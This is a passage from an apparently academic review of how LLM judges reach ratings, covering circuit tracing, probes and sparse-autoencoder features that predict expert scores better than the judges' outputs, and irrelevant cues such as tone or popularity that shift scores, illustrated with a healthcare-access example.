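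The circuit also depends on the texts and wording used to trace it. Circuits traced from two halves of the grammar pairs shared 76% of their connections in Qwen2.5 7B but only 35% in Gemma 3 12B. Rewording the question changed the circuits about as much as using different texts did, and renaming the labels in the prompt, for example from "Sentence" to "Input", changed them more. Larger models may have several equivalent routes to the same rating, in which case there is no single correct list of connections.

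Mukherjee and Sitaram found a related problem with direct logit attribution, a common shortcut that measures only what a component adds directly to the output. Across 41 judges, its ranking of components correlated at only 0.31 with the effects of removing them. Most of the effect (82%) reached the output through later components. Findings that several methods agree on, such as the importance of the middle and late layers, are therefore much better supported than any list of particular heads.

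### What ordered stages imply for holistic judgment

The definition of "holistic" used here concerns only the task and the output, so no finding about a circuit could show that a verdict isn't holistic. People often mean something stronger by the word, that the model forms one undifferentiated impression of the text. The circuits are evidence against this stronger claim, but weaker evidence than they might seem.

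Some of this order is inevitable because a transformer, however it judges, has to process an altered word at that word's position before attention can carry the result to the last position. Three other findings are more informative: the transfer happens in a narrow band of layers, the same band serves all eight kinds of error, and removing a few selected heads ruins relevance judgments while removing random heads does not. An impression formed equally by all parts of the network wouldn't have these properties.

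Davies's test can also be applied to the shared evaluator. The test requires a common component behind all the verdicts that a rule covers. In Gemma 3 12B, the same three heads in layers 45 to 47 contribute to ratings of grammar, entailment and similarity, and to the corresponding labels. A direction taken from the grammar task also raised entailment ratings, which supports Budding's reply to Davies that similar patterns can be enough.

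But the rule these heads support is very simple. They mainly move a signal from the end of the instruction to the position where the rating is due. The rule is roughly "if the assessment is favorable, give a favorable answer", which any competent judge would satisfy. The barrier rule for access to healthcare concerns how the judge reaches that assessment. The missing bus in passage B and the surgeons' refusal in passage D could lower the assessment through unrelated components in earlier layers, and both results could then pass through the same three heads. The shared signal may not even reflect quality alone, since Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Inside the Unfair Judge* that directions for irrelevant cues, such as a prestigious author, can also move scores.

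The circuits also don't show a judge applying stated criteria one by one. Feldhus and colleagues' prompts each ask one short question, such as how grammatical a sentence is, so there are usually no separate criteria to combine. Most of their texts are also short, and their largest model has 27 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial judges. Vasava and Jiang used longer texts, but their prompts supplied a criterion, and they studied only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

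To test how a model judges access to healthcare, a researcher would need texts in which two criteria vary independently. These could be four versions of passage A: the original, one with a $900 fee, one with a clinic three hours away, and one with both problems. If the first three get ratings of 5, 3 and 3, a judge that adds penalties would give the last one a 1, and a judge that counts only the worst problem would give it a 3. The researcher could then trace the fee and the distance separately inside the model. If they affect the rating through different components that meet only in a later layer, and restoring one leaves the effect of the other intact, the model is handling them as separate criteria. If the same components carry both from an early layer on, and neither can be restored without the other, the judgment would be much closer to a single impression.

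## Where the reported score departs from what the model encodes

A judge model can rate passage B, about the distant doctor, too highly because it doesn't encode that patients can't reach care. It can also encode this and still output the wrong digit. The split that Feldhus and colleagues found between a shared evaluator and separate output stages makes this second error possible. To test whether it happens, researchers compare the reported score with a rating calculated directly from the model's activations.

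### Features that track experts' ratings

Haldar and colleagues had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate the 1,600 summaries in SummEval, which 16 older summarization systems produced from the same 100 news articles. Three experts had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence (whether the sentences build on each other), consistency (whether the article supports the claims), fluency (whether the sentences are well formed) and relevance (whether the summary picks out what matters). The researchers used the median of the three ratings as the correct rating. Each model got a separate prompt for each criterion, with a definition and a description of all five levels.

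The researchers recorded the residual stream at layer 53, at the last token before the rating, and broke it down with published sparse autoencoders. They then looked for features that go with high or low expert ratings. For each criterion, they divided 1,280 training summaries into high-rated ones (4 or 5) and low-rated ones (1 to 3), and counted how many of each activated a given feature. They measured the imbalance with

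h = 2 · (arcsin √p − arcsin √q)

where p is the share of high-rated summaries among those that activate the feature, and q is the share among all training summaries. For coherence, q is 0.486. If a feature is active on 100 summaries and only 30 of them are high-rated, h is −0.38, so the feature marks a fault. The researchers kept features with h above 0.2 or below −0.2, provided that a significance test also made chance an unlikely explanation.

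In Gemma 3, 132 to 152 features were ever active for each criterion, and 42 to 87 of these passed. In Qwen 3.5, 44 to 75 passed. When the researchers shuffled the expert ratings among the summaries, an average of only 2 to 5 features per criterion passed in Gemma 3, so most of the associations are not due to chance.

The features also depended on the criterion. The researchers selected features separately on two halves of the training data. In Gemma 3, the two sets for the same criterion shared 86% of their features (as a share of the smaller set), while sets for different criteria shared 62%. In Qwen 3.5, the figures were 83% and 40%. So neither judge relied on one fixed signal for "good summary" at this point in the network. But each prompt named one criterion, so the result doesn't show what a judge does when it is asked for an overall verdict.

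In seven of the eight combinations of judge and criterion, more features marked faults than merits. For consistency in Gemma 3, the split was 66 to 21. The selection method favors fault features when most summaries are good, so these counts alone don't show that the judges are more sensitive to faults than to merits. Experts rated 1,160 of the 1,280 training summaries high for fluency. A feature active only on high-rated summaries would get an h of 0.62, while one active only on low-rated summaries would get −2.52. For coherence, the numbers of high- and low-rated summaries were nearly equal, and the excess of fault features was small in Gemma 3 and reversed in Qwen 3.5. Relevance is the best evidence for a real asymmetry, because both judges had more fault features than the imbalance in ratings would explain.

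### Probes against reported scores

For each criterion, Haldar and colleagues then trained a probe to predict the expert rating from the selected features. They tested it on the 320 remaining summaries and compared it with the judge's reported score. The table gives agreement with the experts on Krippendorff's alpha, where a value below 0 means more disagreement than chance would produce:

| Criterion | Gemma 3, reported | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, reported | Qwen 3.5, probe |
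|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probe did better than the reported score in seven of eight cases, although the differences for relevance are small enough to be due to chance. The exception was consistency in Gemma 3. Probes trained on the whole residual stream gave similar results, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether the autoencoders found the model's true features.

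Most of the large jump for fluency reflects how the judges used the scale. Suppose that experts rate five summaries 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, and a judge rates them 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2. The judge ranks them in the same order as the experts, but alpha is −0.55. Something similar happened in SummEval, where the median expert rating for fluency was 5 for 86% of the summaries. Gemma 3 matched the expert median on only 13% of all summaries and usually gave lower scores, but its unrounded scores still had a weak positive rank correlation with the expert ratings (0.251). The judges may have followed their instructions more literally than the experts did, because the definition of fluency mentions capitalization errors and the summaries were entirely in lower case.

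Haldar and colleagues therefore trained another model on the same expert ratings, using only the probabilities the judge gave to the five digits. Agreement on fluency rose to 0.380 for Gemma 3 and 0.392 for Qwen 3.5. So about four fifths of Gemma 3's improvement did not require access to its activations. The probe's remaining advantage, 0.178 for Gemma 3 and 0.208 for Qwen 3.5, is better evidence of information that the output lacks. One expert's agreement with the median of the other two averaged 0.571 for fluency, about the same as the probe's agreement with the median of all three.

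It is less clear what the selected features represent. The four sets for Gemma 3 contain 140 different features, and 113 of them have a label on Neuronpedia. The largest recognizable groups concern numbers or quantities (36) and code (21). Only a few labels, such as "errors and mistakes", relate to judging a text. The labels are based on general web text and may not describe what a feature does in a grading prompt. But the researchers recorded the activations just before the model output a digit, so features for numbers may help to produce the score rather than assess the summary. In that case, the probe would partly be reading an earlier version of the score.

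The same articles and summarization systems appeared in the training and test data, so a probe could have learned to recognize a system by its style and predict that system's usual rating. Differences between systems accounted for up to 31% of the variation in expert ratings, while differences between articles accounted for almost none. As a check, the researchers trained a probe on 13 surface properties of the summaries, such as length, punctuation and repeated phrases. Its agreement with the experts was at most 0.138. This makes it less likely that the original probe relied on a system's style, but testing it on systems absent from the training data would have been a stronger check.

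### Other ratings read from inside a model

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that reported scores are unstable and coarse. Twelve judges rated each response ten times, with some randomness in the output. Even the steadiest judges gave their own most frequent rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Ties were also common. On a five-point scale, one Llama 3 judge gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a higher rating in 50.1% of pairs and an equal rating in 42.5%.

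They compared sampled ratings from 1 to 10 with the expected score and with linear probes. They had trained the probes to separate preferred from rejected responses. The table gives average accuracy on pairs and average correlation with reference ratings for single responses:

| Judge and task | Sampled rating | Expected score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, pairs | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B, pairs | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
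| Phi-4, single responses | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B, single responses | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

For Phi-4, the expected score was as good as the probe on pairs and better on single responses, so there was little reason to probe the model. For Qwen3 14B, the output probabilities were a poor guide to quality, and the probe recovered much of the missing information. But on single responses, the ordinary rating beat the probe in both models. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on pairs pushed the probes' outputs toward the extremes, which would make them poor at reproducing a graded scale.

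Mukherjee and Sitaram found a much larger gap on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part contains pairs in which the answer that looks better is worse. Averaged over both orders of the answers, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human label 45.6% of the time, while probes on the same judges' activations matched it 84.6% of the time. However, always choosing the shorter answer would have been right 79.9% of the time, so a probe could do well by learning that rule. After the researchers removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and position, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

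Across eight benchmarks, the probes' advantage was generally larger where length alone better predicted the human label (rank correlation 0.90). On JudgeBench, where length barely predicted the label, the best probes were right 54.8% of the time and the order-averaged verdicts 54.5%. The probes also had no advantage on two benchmarks in which judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric. The running example uses this format, so it would be a mistake to expect the large results from LLMBar to carry over to ratings of access to healthcare.

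The SummEval judges also scored one text at a time, and there the probes usually did better. Mukherjee and Sitaram mention another exception, a 2025 paper by Lai and colleagues that improved single-text scores by combining the logits of the rating digits from several layers. They propose that reading the activations helps when the error arises in the output stage. That fits the fluency scores, which were too low but partly in the right order. But the explanation is rather loose, because usually the only way to learn where the error arises is to compare the output with a probe.

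The most practical use of such probes may be in small models. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to assess solutions to math and science problems on criteria such as logic and factual accuracy. On most tasks, probes scored more than 20 percentage points higher than the same models did when prompted for a rating. The probes scored 80% to 90% at separating high from low quality, but only 50% to 60% at predicting the exact rating on five levels. The labels came from a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, so these figures measure how well a small model's activations predict a larger model's ratings and don't directly show how well the probes agree with people.

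### Expert-judged writing and reward models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores a response by how much people are likely to prefer it. *JudgeBreak*, presented at ICML 2026, compared reward models with probes on the activations of Qwen3-32B in 95 settings, including creative writing, summaries and safety. The probes identified the better text 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or an unprepared GPT-5.4 judge. They were the most accurate in only 43 settings, fewer than half, so much of their average lead comes from large differences in some settings.

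The largest gap was on creative writing rated by experts. The probes were right 96% of the time on individual criteria, and the reward models only 11% to 15%. Random choices would be right half the time. Reversing the reward models' choices would make them right 85% to 89% of the time, so their scores contained most of the relevant information, but with the wrong sign. The probes were trained on labels that indicated the direction of the experts' preferences.

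Reward models and ready-made judges sometimes do better than this on creative writing. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested ready-made judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with human preferences 73% of the time. The experts in *JudgeBreak* may value different things from Reddit users. Where annotators disagreed about quality, every method in *JudgeBreak*, including the probes, stayed near chance.

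In the SummEval experiment, Haldar and colleagues compared a model's activations with the same model's score. *JudgeBreak* compares one model's activations with other models' outputs, so the gap could come from differences between the models and their training as well as from information lost between activations and output.

### Does the probe do the judging?

All the supervised probes may learn the task from their labels instead of finding a judgment the model has already made. Suppose a model's activations separately represent price, distance and whether a provider accepts the patient. A probe trained on health researchers' ratings could learn how to weight the three and predict overall access to care very well, even if the model never combined them. The usual safeguards against probes that detect the topic or the wording wouldn't reveal this, because the probe would be using the right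 information.

Haldar and colleagues answer that their probes are simple and use only a few dozen features. This limits what a probe can learn, but a weighted sum of three facts about access is simple enough that a probe could still learn it. Their experiment with the output probabilities is a better answer because it gave the same labels to a model that received only the output. Mukherjee and Sitaram tried something similar by retraining a judge with 24 billion parameters on the same 3,349 labels as a probe. The retrained judge was right 65.9% of the time, the original judge 70.0% and the probe 75.3%. But retraining made the judge worse overall, and Mukherjee and Sitaram acknowledge that better-tuned retraining might not.

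The most direct answer is to use no labels. Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*. For each pair of texts, they gave the model two prompts that were identical except for the last token. One ended by stating that the better text was Choice 1, and the other that it was Choice 2. The method then has three steps:

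1. Subtract from each activation vector the average for all prompts with the same ending, which removes the general difference between "1" and "2".
2. Subtract the second vector of each pair from the first, which removes everything the two prompts have in common.
3. Find the direction along which these differences vary most.

If the model represents which statement is correct, the direction found by a label-free probe should separate pairs in which Choice 1 is better from those in which Choice 2 is better. The probe doesn't determine which end of the direction means "Choice 1 is better", so someone still has to decide that, but doing so takes far less information than thousands of ratings. In four families of models, these probes agreed with human judgments better than prompting did in all but one test, which involved the smallest model.

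In Llama 3.1 70B, the label-free directions from six datasets were mostly similar to each other and transferred well to other datasets. A direction from a dataset about everyday timing reached an F1 score of 0.99 on choosing the right ending for a story. Probes trained on human labels fitted their own datasets better but transferred less well, and their directions had little in common. Maiya and colleagues conclude that training on labels shifts a probe from a general feature of judgment toward a particular task. This partly confirms the objection, since a supervised probe's success on expert ratings probably reflects both what the model already encoded and what the probe learned from the experts.

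Even a direction found without labels might not affect the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether their judges used the preferences that the probes decoded. Haldar and colleagues likewise describe their evidence as correlational.

### Scores that move for the wrong reasons

A score can also depart from the model's assessment of a text because something irrelevant influences it. Xu and colleagues tested seven such cues on seven judges, using 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. They added a favorable or an unfavorable version of each cue to an answer and kept its factual content the same. For popularity, for example, the favorable version was a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, and the unfavorable one that 87% had found it unhelpful. These are the average changes in the scores that Llama 3.1 8B gave on a scale from 1 to 10:

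| Cue | Favorable version | Unfavorable version |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity with earlier reviewers | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Social identity of the author | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Academic-style authority | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Length | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Claims about careful revision | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Model named as the source | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |

Unfavorable cues lowered the average score in all seven judges, from 0.36 points in GPT-4.1 to 0.94 in Qwen3 14B. Favorable cues had much smaller effects overall, and a claim of popularity lowered the score in Llama 3.1. It is debatable whether every cue is irrelevant. A judge that can't check an answer might reasonably give some weight to a note that 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful. But that note contains no information about whether patients in passage B can reach a doctor.

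To see how the cues act inside a judge, the researchers examined three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. For each cue, they took pairs of prompts with and without it and calculated the difference in activations at the last token:

Δh = h(with cue) − h(without cue)

They used only pairs in which the cue had clearly moved the score in the expected direction, with a threshold of two points. They then reduced the differences to a single direction in several ways. One was to take the geometric median, which outliers affect less than the mean. Another was to take the direction along which the differences varied most. A third was to train a classifier to separate clean activations from strongly shifted ones and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary. Methods of the same kind gave almost identical directions, with cosines of at least 0.91. Directions from summarizing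 the differences agreed less with those from classifiers, with cosines of 0.55 to 0.65, but they were still more similar than unrelated directions, which would have a cosine near 0.

The researchers tested the directions for three unfavorable cues by steering. Adding a cue's direction to the activations for a clean answer lowered the score, as the cue itself would have. Subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue returned the score nearly to its original level. At least 93% of the outputs were still valid ratings. Random vectors of the same length shifted the scores by less than a tenth as much.

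These directions probably contain a general push toward low scores as well as the cue, because the researchers built them from cases in which the score had moved. Their control experiment supports this. The direction for a different cue had 40% to 50% of the effect of the right one, still well above that of a random vector. The direction for unpopularity worked best at layer 31 of 32 in Llama 3.1, where almost no computation remains before the output, so steering there may affect the digits more than the assessment behind them.

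Xu and colleagues call the directions a "sufficient interventional handle", meaning that moving activations along them is enough to control the score. They don't claim that the cues normally change the score this way, and they say that testing this would require other experiments, such as patching along particular paths.

The directions also helped predict bad judgments. The researchers measured how far each layer's activations extended along them and trained a simple classifier to predict whether an unfavorable cue would lower the score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in training, its AUC was 0.82, which means that given a random affected judgment and a random unaffected one, the classifier assigns the affected one the higher risk 82% of the time. A language model that saw only the text reached about 0.63. A more complex classifier did better on familiar benchmarks but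 reached only 0.75 on the new ones.

Detecting the cue was much easier, with an AUC of about 0.97, and it worked even when the score had not changed. A judge can therefore encode that an answer is unpopular without changing the answer's score.

Not every such influence has a simple form. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines five reward models and sorts their preferences, including those for length, overconfidence and flattery, by whether a linear correction is enough.

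### What could happen to passage B

Suppose that someone rewrites passage B cheerfully without changing the facts: "A wonderful doctor is just three hours away, and the bus is enjoying its retirement." Access is as poor as before. A researcher has a well-tested probe for access, with readings from −1 (poor) to 1 (good), and compares it with the reported score for both versions:

| Access reading, plain → cheerful | Reported score, plain → cheerful | Likely explanation |
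|---|---|---|
| −0.9 → −0.9 | 1 → 3 | The model still encodes poor access, but tone moves the score |
| −0.9 → 0.1 | 1 → 3 | Tone changes how the model encodes access, or the probe responds to tone |
| −0.9 → −0.9 | 3 → 3 | Tone has no effect, and the judge may use the scale generously |

The first row is consistent with the evidence so far, but nobody has tested it for access to healthcare. Tone had the weakest unfavorable effect of the seven cues in Llama 3.1, so a note that most readers disliked the passage might well have a larger one. However, the texts in that experiment were answers to questions, where tone is weak evidence of whether an answer is correct. With access to healthcare, tone and content usually go together, so a model is more likely to associate them.

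The answer format can also make the reported score differ from what the model encodes. A judge could rate passage B at 3 out of 5 but answer "No" when asked whether patients there have good access, as Gemma 3 did with the sentences about the boy and the lake. In the third row, a correction fitted to the reported scores might be enough, as it largely was for fluency. In the first row, a cheerful passage about poor access and a plain passage about moderate access can get the same score, so correcting the score alone cannot distinguish them.

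A researcher could try to remove the influence of tone by subtracting its direction from the activations. When Mukherjee and Sitaram did this for length, it eliminated the judges' preference for long answers, but the judges' verdicts agreed with people's no more often than before. Removing the tone direction might likewise give the plain and cheerful versions of passage B the same score without making that score reflect the poor access the model encodes.
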